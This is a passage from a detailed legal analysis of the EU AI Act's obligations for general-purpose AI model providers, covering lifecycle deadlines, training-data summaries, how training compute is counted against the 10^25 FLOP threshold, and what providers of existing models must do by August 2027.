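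OpenAI's deadline for GPT-5 depends on the model's pre-training run as well as its release date. If the run was new, GPT-5 was a new model and OpenAI had to comply from the day of release. If OpenAI built it on the same run as a model already sold in Europe, the Commission's rule gives the company until August 2027 to comply.

Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) nevertheless treats the release date as decisive. The think tank criticised OpenAI, Google and Mistral for releasing GPT-5, Gemini 3 and the Mistral 3 models after 2 August 2025 without proper training summaries. It quotes the full passage on training data from GPT-5's system card, OpenAI's description of the model and its safety tests. The passage lists public information, data from partners, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. Open Future may be right about GPT-5, but the passage does not prove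 it because it does not mention an earlier model or a pre-training run.

Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reports that the Commission was still assessing whether newer models had to comply immediately. This apparent uncertainty is to be expected under the lifecycle rule, since the Commission needs to know which earlier model, if any, a new one was developed from before it can tell which deadline applies.

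OpenAI later answered the question for some of GPT-5's successors in its training summaries, which have a "model dependencies" field where a provider states whether a model is a modification of an earlier one. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) states that the company did not make GPT-5.2 by modifying or fine-tuning an earlier model, and gives 11 December 2025 as the date it reached the EU market. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) state the same about those models, and give market dates of 23 April 2026 for GPT-5.5 and 3 September 2026 for GPT-6 Astra.

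By OpenAI's own account, these are three new models, so none of them gets the later deadline. OpenAI declares that neither GPT-5.2 nor GPT-5.5 is a modification of any earlier model, although their names suggest that they are updates of GPT-5.

Each summary also covers "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", a phrase that matches the Commission's concept, so OpenAI can use one summary for a whole line of versions. OpenAI does not name those versions, so a reader cannot tell from the GPT-5.2 summary which later releases it covers.

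GPT-5.4, for example, could belong to GPT-5.2's lifecycle or have its own. In its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI calls the model the latest reasoning model in the "GPT-5 series" and compares it mainly with GPT-5.2 Thinking, explaining that there is no GPT-5.3 Thinking. But a "series" may be only a product line, and comparing two models does not show that one descends from the other.

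OpenAI's summaries also list older models that generated training data for newer ones: GPT-5, the o-series and the GPT-4 family for GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 for GPT-6 Astra. Training a new model on an older model's output should not carry over the older model's deadline. The lifecycle rule covers further development of a model, and using its output to train another model does not develop the first one. If it did, almost any new model could qualify for the later deadline through a model from before August 2025.

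The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, evaluated an earlier GPT-5.5 summary dated 26 June 2026. Its evaluation describes GPT-5.5 as a new model but records the publication date as 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5. OpenAI's current summary, updated on 29 July 2026, gives April 2026. The August date is unexplained and may have been a mistake. Both dates fall after the cut-off, so the discrepancy doesn't affect whether the transition period applies.

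### What other providers have published

OpenAI and other providers were late in publishing their training data summaries. Clifford Chance notes that a provider has to publish the summary by the time it places a new model on the market. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, a March 2026 article in Tech Policy Press, reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published any. GPT-5.2 had been on the EU market for almost three months by then.

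Many more summaries have appeared since. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* counts 80, including ones for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Muse Spark, Mistral Large 3 and xAI's Grok 4.5. The group also lists 46 models that in its preliminary view need a summary but do not appear to have one. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are on neither list.

The list of missing summaries may include models that have until 2027, such as Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. If it built both models on the same pre-training run, the Commission's rule would give Opus 4.1 the later deadline. Otherwise, the summary for Opus 4.1 is overdue. The names alone do not show whether the models share a run.

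Other models on the list may already have a summary under a different name. The AI Accountability Lab found one for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.6 Terra. If the three share a pre-training run, OpenAI could argue that one document covers them all, though stating this in the document would help readers.

Microsoft has already published summaries for its small language models Phi-1 and Phi-2, both from 2023, though it had until August 2027 to do so.

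### When another company modifies the model

The lifecycle rule covers only work by the original provider or on its behalf. When another company modifies the model, the European Commission considers that company the provider of the modified model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's compute.

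For a model that took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the limit is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. This is above the systemic-risk threshold and far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the limit, but expects more will as companies spend more on adapting models.

The Commission chose a relative limit because training a larger model on the same amount of additional data takes more compute. Under a fixed limit, a company could train a small model on far more new data than a large one before becoming a provider.

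If a company cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, the fallback limit is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a quarter of the limit in the example. A company that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the model in the example would have no provider duties if it knew the original figure, but would become a provider if it could not find out or estimate it. Publishing the compute figure for a very large model can therefore spare companies that modify it from provider duties.

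The final rule also leaves a gap just above the threshold. A company might take an existing model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and add 2.5 × 10^24. The total of 1.05 × 10^25 would put the model in the systemic-risk class, but the modification uses slightly less than a third of the original compute. Under the draft, the company would have become the provider of a systemic-risk model if it knew the original figure. Under the final Guidelines, the modification is below the indicative limit, although the Commission could still find it significant.

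A company that does become a provider has limited general duties. Its documentation, copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the modification and the data used for it. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified one is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the company must notify the Commission and meet the other systemic-risk duties.

The European Commission does not state a separate deadline for companies that significantly change an existing model. Clifford Chance concludes that the rules seem to apply immediately to a company that does so on or after 2 August 2025. The firm notes that the Commission avoids expressly calling the result a new model, and the firm expects questions about how this will work in practice.

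Its conclusion is still the better one, because the company becomes the provider of the modified model, and that model first reaches the market when the company releases it. A different provider released the original, which is also a different model according to Recital 97. If the company released its modified model in the EU before 2 August 2025, that model is an existing one and has the later deadline.

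This means the deadline for the same technical work depends on who does it. If the original provider spends 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP on retraining its 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP model and releases the new version in January 2027, the provider has until August to comply. If another company does the same with a copy of the model, that company must comply in January.

The Commission justifies the duties of such companies by arguing that the original provider cannot foresee how others' modifications will change the systemic risk. This argument makes sense once the original provider has assessed its own model, but during the transition period it may not have done so yet. The company modifying the model may then have to assess its version before anyone has had to assess the original. It may also have to do so without the documentation that the original provider owes to firms building on its model, which is not due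 until August 2027.

It can also be unclear who has modified a model. Many companies fine-tune models through the provider's API, so the parameters never leave the provider's servers. The European Commission decides case by case who counts as the modifier, and it considers control over the parameters an important factor. If the original provider counts as the modifier, the result stays within the existing model's lifecycle and keeps its deadline. A company that downloads the parameters and retrains them on its own computers is much more likely to count as the modifier. It should record how much compute it uses, since it may have to show that it stayed below the limit.

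## How is an older model's training compute counted, and which models exceed the threshold?

A provider has to count nearly all the computation that made its model more capable, including fine-tuning and the generation of private training data. It can estimate the total, as long as it believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, had identified 32 finished models that probably reach 10^25 FLOP. Most of its figures are outside estimates, because few developers publish their own.

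### What counts

Article 51(2) refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training. Under Recital 111, this includes computation intended to improve the model's capabilities "prior to deployment", such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's general rule, in the annex to its Guidelines, is that providers should count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes any computation that directly changed the model's parameters, such as reinforcement learning.

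Synthetic data is material that a model generated for use in training. If the data is not publicly accessible, the provider counts the computation used to generate it, including for samples it discarded. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count the computation for all 100, because it needed them to find the ten.

Counting the compute used to generate discarded synthetic data can put a model over the threshold. Suppose a provider used an older model with 400 billion parameters to write 5 trillion tokens of exercises (a token is a word or part of a word), kept the best tenth, and then trained a new model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the exercises took 2 × 400 billion × 5 trillion = 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold. If only the exercises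 it kept counted, the total would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the threshold.

The same rule probably covers much of the computation in reinforcement learning, where the model makes many attempts at a problem and the provider trains it on the results. The Commission does not discuss this case, but the attempts are non-public data that the provider generated for training.

If a provider merges the parameters of several models, it adds up the computation behind all of them. Merging two models trained separately with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each produces a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the two share a pre-training run, it would make sense to count that run only once, since it happened only once. A provider that starts training from an existing model's parameters also has to include the computation that produced them.

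This broad count applies only to the systemic-risk threshold. For the 10^23 FLOP rule of thumb, the Commission counts only computation that directly changed the parameters. A provider that has calculated this narrower figure can't compare it as is with the 10^25 threshold.

### What does not count

The Commission lets providers leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, which may be impossible to tell apart from other public data
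- evaluations and adversarial testing, if they serve only to examine the model
- experiments that helped only by teaching the developers something, including failed attempts at synthetic data whose results they discarded
- training the parent model used in distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers during reinforcement learning
- repeating intermediate calculations to save memory

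Some of these exclusions leave out compute that Recital 111 would count. For example, a developer trains a reward model to improve the main model, which fits the recital's description of work "intended to enhance" capabilities. A court could therefore count more compute than the Commission does. The difference would matter only for models near the threshold.

Excluding a parent model's training can determine whether a model exceeds the threshold. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), a paper on training families of language models, gives three figures for Google's Gemma 3 12B. The model's own training took 1.34 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding the computation used to produce the larger parent model's outputs, from which Gemma learned, gives 2.46 × 10^24, and adding the parent's own training gives 5.80 × 10^24. The Commission excludes the parent's training but probably includes the production of its outputs,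 so the middle figure best matches its rules. Gemma 3 12B is below the threshold on all three counts. A model that took four times as much computation for each part would be at 9.8 × 10^24 under the Commission's rules, but at 2.3 × 10^25 with the parent's training included.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) had warned in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that developers could use distillation to stay below the threshold. They recommended that regulators allow for savings of up to about tenfold when counting the compute of distilled models. The Commission made no such adjustment.

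It is less clear how this exclusion fits with the rule that everything a provider develops from one pre-training run is the same model. If a small distilled version belongs to its parent's lifecycle, it is in the systemic-risk class whenever the parent is, regardless of its own compute. The exclusion makes more sense if the small model can count as a separate model, for example because it had its own large pre-training run. The question matters for OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, which Epoch AI considers probably below 10^25 FLOP because of their size, while it places the full o1 and o3 above that threshold.

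### How to estimate the total

The Commission describes two methods and allows others. The first uses hardware records:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of processors, L is how long they ran, in seconds, H is the peak speed of one processor in FLOP per second, and U is the average share of that peak they achieved. If the number of processors changed during training, the provider calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results.

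The second method uses the model's size and the amount of training data:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula 6 × P × D, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and another four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Tokens are counted each time the model trains on them. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained a model with 164 passes over the same 61 billion tokens, so D is about 10 trillion.

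Meta's Llama 3.1 405B clearly exceeds the threshold. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model, reports that it has 405 billion parameters and that Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure that Meta reports. This is almost four times the threshold, and fine-tuning would add to it.

The hardware figures are consistent with this. Meta used up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 processors, which ran at 38% to 43% of their peak speed, or 380 to 430 trillion operations a second each. At 400 trillion each, they would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

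DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, requires more care. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it consists of many specialised parts and uses only a few of them for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion parameters in total, 37 billion of them active for any one token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The result depends on which parameter count goes into the formula:

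| Parameters used | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold |
| Total | 6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion | 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold |

The lower figure is correct, because parameters that aren't used to process a token add almost no computation. The European Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, but it offers the formula only for dense models, in which every parameter is used for every token. For other models, its more general method multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, which in effect counts only active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, also uses active parameters for mixture-of-experts models.

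DeepSeek's hardware records support the lower figure too. The company reports 2.788 million processor-hours, or about 10^10 processor-seconds, on Nvidia's H800, a close relative of the H100. To reach 10^25 FLOP, each processor would have had to average almost 1,000 trillion operations a second, more than twice what Meta achieved. DeepSeek did much of the training in a low-precision number format that lets processors work faster, but the Commission counts every operation the same regardless of precision.

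The processor-hours leave out earlier research and experiments, most of which the Commission would exclude anyway. DeepSeek also distilled reasoning skills into V3 from one of its R1 models. R1's training does not count towards V3's total, but generating R1's outputs does if those outputs are not public. V3 would reach the threshold only if generating them took twice as much computation as V3's own training, which is very unlikely.

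### What the 30% margin does near the threshold

The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate within 30% of the reported figure. For a model estimated at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the true total could be from 8.4 × 10^24 to 1.56 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model may be below the threshold.

The provider still has to notify the Commission, because the Guidelines base notification on the estimated value. It can't subtract the margin and report 8.4 × 10^24, but it can make a better estimate. If that is below 10^25, the presumption no longer applies according to the provider's own figures.

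The margin also means that a model estimated to be below the threshold could exceed it. An estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, for example, is compatible with a true total of 1.04 × 10^25. Any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 is too close to the threshold to show whether the model exceeds it.

Article 51(2) refers to the computation actually used, with no margin for error. If a provider honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP and better evidence later shows 1.02 × 10^25, the model was over the threshold all along. A well-documented estimate should help the provider argue against a fine, but it would not keep the model out of the systemic-risk class. A provider that knows of two estimates, one above the threshold and one below, would struggle to defend reporting only the lower one as its best judgement.

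### When records are missing

The Commission justified the margin partly by the difficulty of estimating compute before training ends. For older models, training ended years ago, and the difficulty is instead that some of the records may be gone.

The number of parameters is the easiest input to recover, because a provider that still has the model can count them. Training logs or a published paper may give the number of tokens, and invoices or job logs may show how many processors ran and for how long. The compute used to generate discarded synthetic data is more likely to be missing, because few developers had a reason to record it before the Act.

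A provider may never have had some of the information it needs. Pistillo and Villalobos mention Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of GPT-4 and ChatGPT. A company that trained a model this way can count the tokens it received, but to calculate the compute used to generate them, it would also need the number of active parameters in the other company's model.

The Guidelines have no fallback figure for an original provider that has lost its compute records, so it has to make its own approximation. It must document its assumptions and the uncertainty. If it notifies the Commission, it should give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how it filled the gaps. The fixed limits described in Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* are only for firms that modify someone else's model.

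Missing records matter little if the model is far from the threshold. Unrecorded computation can only raise the total, so a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP of documented pre-training exceeds the threshold regardless of what is missing. A model whose surviving records add up to 9 × 10^24 FLOP is much harder to classify, because a modest amount of unrecorded fine-tuning would take it over. If its provider cannot narrow the uncertainty to 30%, it is safer to notify the Commission, which can designate a model whose provider wrongly failed to notify and can fine the provider.

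Benchmark scores are a poor substitute for records of training compute. Epoch AI estimates compute from these scores when developers disclose too little. When it tested the method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, the method wrongly placed two models above the threshold, estimating Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 7.9 × 10^24, and a Llama 3 model at 2.0 × 10^25 instead of 6.3 × 10^24.

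### When later training takes a model over the threshold

The model in the earlier example had used 8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute when it was released in 2024, and 1.1 × 10^25 after more training in 2026. It crosses the threshold only if the later training counts. Its provider could argue that the total became final on release, however much training followed, because Recital 111 mentions only work done "prior to deployment".

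The European Commission takes the opposite view and wants to be notified whenever the total crosses the threshold, even after release. Its view is better supported, because Article 51(2) sets no date after which training stops counting, and a recital cannot narrow an article. Recital 111 also only lists what the total "includes", so it does not rule out other work. The recital and the article are compatible anyway if "deployment" means the release of the version in question, because the provider does the training for a 2026 version before releasing it.

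The provider's reading would also create a loophole. Pistillo and Villalobos described a developer that keeps a model just below the threshold and then fine-tunes it heavily instead of training a larger one from scratch. They concluded that fine-tuning probably counts under the AI Act, but found it unclear whether all fine-tuning counts or only amounts above some minimum. For American rules, they proposed counting fine-tuning only if it exceeded 15% of the original training compute, roughly the point at which they expected a measurable improvement in general performance.

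The Commission set no minimum size for an update to count, so small updates add up. Ten updates of 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP each would take a model from 9 × 10^24 to 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold, even though each uses less than 2% of the original training compute.

Treating the 2026 version as a new model would change only the deadline. The total would still be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold, because the new model would start from the old one's parameters, and the computation used to produce them counts.

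The transition period covers only models that cross the threshold before the period ends. If an existing model crosses the threshold in October 2027, its provider has only the usual two weeks to notify. Training by other companies counts toward the original provider's total only if they do it on the provider's behalf.

### Which existing models exceed the threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos reported from Epoch AI's data that about 20 models appeared to be over the threshold at the end of December 2024. Epoch AI's list from about mid-2025 has 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP. One of them, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training. The table shows the other 32, with figures in units of 10^25 FLOP.

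| Basis of the figure | Models |
|---|---|
| Published by the developer | Llama 3.1 405B (3.8), Inflection-2 (1.0) |
| Calculated from parameters and training data | ByteDance's Doubao-pro (2.5), Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B (1.8), Zhipu's GLM-4 (1.2), Aramco Metabrain AI (1.1), Huawei's Pangu Ultra (1.1) |
| Estimated mainly from hardware, training time or cost | Grok-3 (46), Gemini 1.0 Ultra (5.0), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.4), Grok-2 (3.0), GPT-4 (2.1), Mistral Large 2 (2.1), Mistral Large (1.1) |
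| Estimated from benchmark scores | GPT-4.5 (6.4), GPT-4o (3.8), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.6), GLM-4-Plus (3.6), GPT-4 Turbo (2.2), Claude 3 Opus (1.6), Gemini 1.5 Pro (1.6) |
| Estimated by comparison with related models | Claude Opus 4 (15), Claude Sonnet 4 (5.0), Inflection-2.5 (1.0) |
| Judged likely to be over, with no figure | GPT-4.1, o1, o3, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sora, Veo 2, Veo 3 |

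These models are candidates for the 2027 deadline, but the number that legally qualifies may differ. Epoch AI did not check whether each model had reached the EU market before 2 August 2025, and some of the Chinese models may never have reached it. Several entries may also legally count as one model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built o1 and o3 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If all three share GPT-4o's pre-training run, the Commission would treat them as a single model.

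Six of the models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so they could be on either side of the threshold even if the estimates met the Commission's 30% standard. Inflection-2 is the closest to the threshold, because its developer reported 10^25 FLOP and the Act requires more than that. The evidence that Inflection-2.5 exceeds the threshold is weaker still. Its developer reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be about 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI raised its estimate for Inflection-2.5 to 10^25 FLOP because the model outperforms Inflection-2.

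Other entries are much less doubtful. Grok-3, released by xAI in February 2025, was the first model Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP. In its wider database, Epoch AI expects figures labelled "Confident" to be right within a factor of three and those labelled "Speculative" within a factor of thirty. Even if the Grok-3 estimate were thirty times too high, the model's training compute would be about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, still above the threshold.

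The list is also incomplete. It omits xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, a guide for developers, names as a model over the threshold. Epoch AI identified another 22 models that it believes are below 10^25 FLOP but cannot confidently rule out, including the video generators Kling and Seedance. For some, the range of plausible estimates spans the threshold, and for others, too little information is public to make an estimate.

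## What must the provider of an existing model do by 2 August 2027?

The provider of an existing model has the same duties as the provider of a new one. It does not have to retrain the model, and it may leave gaps in its training summary where information about the training data is missing, as long as it explains them. The Commission has made no such concession for the safety duties, which depend mostly on what the model can do now.

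The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that providers of existing models "must comply" by 2 August 2027. Article 111(3) requires them to "take the necessary steps in order to comply", which a provider might read as a duty to make a reasonable effort. The Commission's reading is better, because a deadline would mean little if a provider could still be working towards compliance after it.

### Technical documentation and information for other firms

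The technical documentation, which the provider does not have to publish, covers the model's architecture, training process, training and testing data, computing resources and energy consumption.

A provider that still has the model can describe its architecture without any old records. Energy use is harder to report, because few developers measured it for each training run. Annex XI to the Act allows an estimate based on the computing resources used. For a model of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, processors each running at 400 trillion operations a second would have needed about 21 million processor-hours. If each drew 700 watts, they would have used about 15 gigawatt-hours, not counting cooling and other equipment.

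For systemic-risk models, the documentation must also describe the evaluations and adversarial testing. The provider can write this part only after testing the model, so it should not leave testing until the summer of 2027.

Firms that build on the model need different information, such as its intended tasks, the formats it accepts, the tools needed to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data. The European Commission expects the provider to supply this without being asked. Many of these firms chose the model years ago and built products on it without this information. If a firm learns of a limitation from the new documents, it may have to change a product already on sale.

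The provider must keep both sets of documents up to date for as long as it develops or supplies the model. If customers now use a 2026 version built on the same pre-training run as the 2024 version, the documents must therefore cover the 2026 version.

### The copyright policy and the training summary

A copyright policy mainly governs how a provider collects data after adopting it. If the provider collected all the training data for an existing model by 2023, a policy adopted in 2027 cannot change how that data was collected, but it does apply to any further training.

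Missing records matter most for the training summary, because it describes training that has already happened. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the provider has to publish. Some entries need only rough figures. For the amount of text, the provider chooses between less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. Other entries need detailed records. The provider has to name every public dataset that made up more than 3% of the public data of its type used in training. If it collected material from websites itself, it must also list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

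A provider that kept its final training text but deleted the web addresses cannot rank the domains. Under paragraph 33 of the notice, if the provider of an existing model cannot supply some information "despite their best efforts", because it is unavailable or retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden, the provider must state the gap in the summary and justify it.

"Best efforts" means that the provider has to search for the information before reporting it as missing. Its justification would be more convincing if it explained which archives it searched, what it found and why it could not reconstruct the rest. Saying only that records from 2023 are incomplete would be a weak justification. The concession covers only the missing information, so a provider that has lost its list of domains still has to name the public datasets it used.

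The provider must publish the summary on its website and wherever it distributes the model. If the provider later trains the model on more data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

### Does the provider have to retrain the model?

In paragraph 111 of the Guidelines, the European Commission says that providers of existing models do not have to retrain them or make them "unlearn" material in any of three situations:

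- It is not possible to do this "for actions performed in the past".
- Some of the information about the training data is not available.
- Retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden.

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that particular data no longer influences it. The provider must disclose and justify each such case in both its copyright policy and its training summary. The summary is public, but the Act does not require providers to publish the policy, so outsiders may see only the explanation in the summary.

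The paragraph is awkwardly written. Missing information is a good reason for an incomplete summary, but it has less to do with whether a company can retrain a model. The list does not include the cost of retraining, since "disproportionate burden" refers to retrieving information. Read literally, the paragraph might not cover a provider that has complete records and enough money to retrain. This matters little in practice, because Article 53 requires a copyright policy and a summary but does not require retraining.

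Suppose a newspaper reserved its articles against data mining in 2022 and a developer copied them anyway in 2023. Under the AI Act, the developer has to adopt a policy that respects such reservations and disclose what it cannot undo. The newspaper can still sue for copyright infringement, because the right to make the reservation comes from a 2019 directive and the Guidelines apply only to the AI Act.

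Paragraph 111 may also limit the safety duties in Article 55, but this is less clear. A provider could argue that it does, because the statement that retraining is not required is unqualified and appears in a passage about all the obligations. On that reading, the provider might refuse to change a 2024 model even if testing in 2027 showed that it gave useful help with biological weapons.

This argument is weak. Two of the three conditions concern information about training data, and the disclosures go into the copyright policy and the training summary, neither of which deals with safety. Reducing a risk that exists in 2027 is also not an action "performed in the past". In any case, non-binding guidelines cannot remove a duty that the Act imposes.

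Article 55 requires the provider to mitigate the risk but lets it choose how, so it does not prescribe retraining either. The provider might block dangerous requests before they reach the model, limit access to vetted customers, or fine-tune the model to refuse such requests. If these measures are not enough, it may have to retrain the model or take it off the market.

### Evaluation, mitigation, incidents and security

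The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is the main guide to the safety duties. It sets out how signatories can meet the duties for systemic-risk models. Independent experts appointed by the AI Office drafted it, and signing it is voluntary.

An existing model is in some ways easier to evaluate than a new one, because the provider can study years of real use and may have test results from the time of release. The Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) lets signatories reuse earlier assessments that are "still appropriate", but many from 2023 or 2024 will not be. Signatories have to test a model with the tools and techniques that likely misusers would have. With better software around it, a 2024 model may be able to do more in 2027 than it could at release, even if its parameters are the same.

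Old tests may also lack the necessary records. Signatories send the AI Office a Model Report, which describes the model, its risks and the safeguards. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so a provider that kept only the scores would probably have to run the tests again. Evaluators should also have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, if that version still exists.

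By 2 August 2027, the provider needs a working process for reporting serious incidents. The European Commission's definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It also covers breaches of fundamental-rights obligations and serious cybersecurity breaches, such as theft of the model's parameters. Under the Code, a signatory has between two and fifteen days, depending on the type of incident, to make an initial report after learning that its model was involved.

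The Act does not specify whether providers must report incidents from before August 2027. If an attack takes place in July 2027 and the provider discovers its model's role in September, the provider should report it, because it learned of the model's involvement after the duty took effect. An incident that the provider investigated and resolved in 2025 probably doesn't need a separate report, because a duty to report "without undue delay" is hard to apply to an incident that old. The risk assessment should still take the incident into account as evidence about the model's risks.

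Cybersecurity may be the lightest of these duties for an old model. The Code's Safety and Security chapter (Samwald et al.) exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing such a model. As downloadable models improve, more models from 2023 and 2024 should qualify for the exemption.

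The exemption apparently applies only if the better downloadable model is also a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, because that is how the Code defines "model". DeepSeek-V3, at about a third of the compute threshold, would not count unless it were in that class for another reason. The exemption also applies only to the Code, and Article 55 still requires an "adequate" level of protection. The provider should therefore keep a written comparison of the two models and continue securing its servers even if the exemption applies.

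### How the Code treats older models

The Code has no transition clause for existing models, and its deadlines are written for models not yet on the market. Signatories adopt a Safety and Security Framework, a document describing how they manage systemic risks, within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. They assess the model before release and give the AI Office the Model Report by release day.

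If a model was released in 2024, its provider can no longer do any of this before release. The sensible solution is to treat 2 August 2027 as the release date. Samwald and colleagues support this indirectly, because they want the Code interpreted according to its purpose and in line with the AI Office's guidance.

Signing the Code does not bring the deadline forward. The European Commission says in its Q&A that the Code neither creates new obligations nor extends existing ones. But a signatory that has released a newer model already has to consider its older ones. In its Framework, it must take account of all the models it supplies and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of them has reached.

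The Code makes one concession to older models. If a model was on the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025, a signatory may use it as a "safe reference model" without first putting it through the full risk assessment. The signatory must know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. Another model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if, compared with the reference model, it raises no materially different risk scenarios, scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and has no known features that would materially increase the risk.

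This can reduce the work for a provider with several existing models. Suppose it released one model in June 2024 and a more capable one in March 2025. If the 2025 model qualifies as a safe reference, the 2024 model may count as similarly safe or safer. The provider would then not have to use outside evaluators for the 2024 model or publish a summary of its Model Report. It would still have to assess the model's risks and write the report, including a justification for the comparison.

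The weakness of this rule is that nobody may have properly assessed the reference model, and a provider can easily have no grounds for concern if it has not looked for any. The provider will have to assess the 2025 model by August 2027 anyway, so it would do well to start with that model. If the assessment finds unacceptable risks, the 2025 model can no longer serve as the reference, and the provider has six months to find another or apply the full rules to the 2024 model.

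A provider evidently cannot use a model as its own reference. The model would always pass, since its scores equal its own. The Code does not expressly rule this out, but it describes the reference as a basis for treating "another model" as safe, which suggests that the comparison needs two models.

Providers that do not sign the Code have the same duties. The European Commission expects them to report how they comply, for instance by comparing their measures with those in the Code, and warns that they may receive more requests for information.

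### When is the notification due?

The two-week notification period is hard to apply to models that met the threshold before the Act existed. The Guidelines set a deadline of 16 August 2025 for models awaiting release, but none for models already on the market.

A provider still has to notify the Commission, even if its two weeks expired long ago, because notification is one of the obligations that Article 111(3) covers. The Commission also has to publish a list of systemic-risk models, which would be badly incomplete without the older ones.

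The case for a notification deadline of 16 August 2025 is stronger. Existing models were probably already in the systemic-risk class by then, and it would help the Commission to know early which models are involved. But Article 111(3) makes no exception for notification, and the Commission's Q&A on the Code, last updated in July 2026, describes notification as a duty for models "to be placed on the EU market".

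Another possible date for notification is 16 August 2027. If the Act applies to existing models only from 2 August 2027, as the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* suggest, the two-week notification period could start on that day. The difficulty is that a provider could then still have to notify after 2 August 2027, the deadline for meeting its obligations.

The best reading is therefore that the notification must reach the Commission by 2 August 2027, although neither the Commission nor a court has confirmed this. A provider that meets this date would also be on time if the deadline turned out to be two weeks later.

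A provider that wants to argue that its model does not present systemic risks has good reason to notify earlier, because it submits its arguments with the notification. Its duties continue until the Commission tells it that it has accepted those arguments. The Act sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, so a provider that waits until July 2027 should expect to comply in full before it receives one.

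Providers must send notifications to the AI Office through EU SEND, a secure platform for submitting documents. They must also use it for incident reports, Frameworks and Model Reports, according to the European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model is one whose parameters the developer has published. Above the threshold, it loses the exemptions for free and open-source models, so its provider has to prepare the full documentation.

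Some open-weight models would not qualify for those exemptions anyway. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 405B requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate licence. The European Commission lists restrictions based on the number of users among the terms that disqualify a licence.

The paperwork is manageable. Meta can publish the documentation and training summary for Llama on its website and on the pages where it offers the model. It cannot contact everyone who downloaded Llama in 2024, and it does not control copies that other people have uploaded elsewhere.

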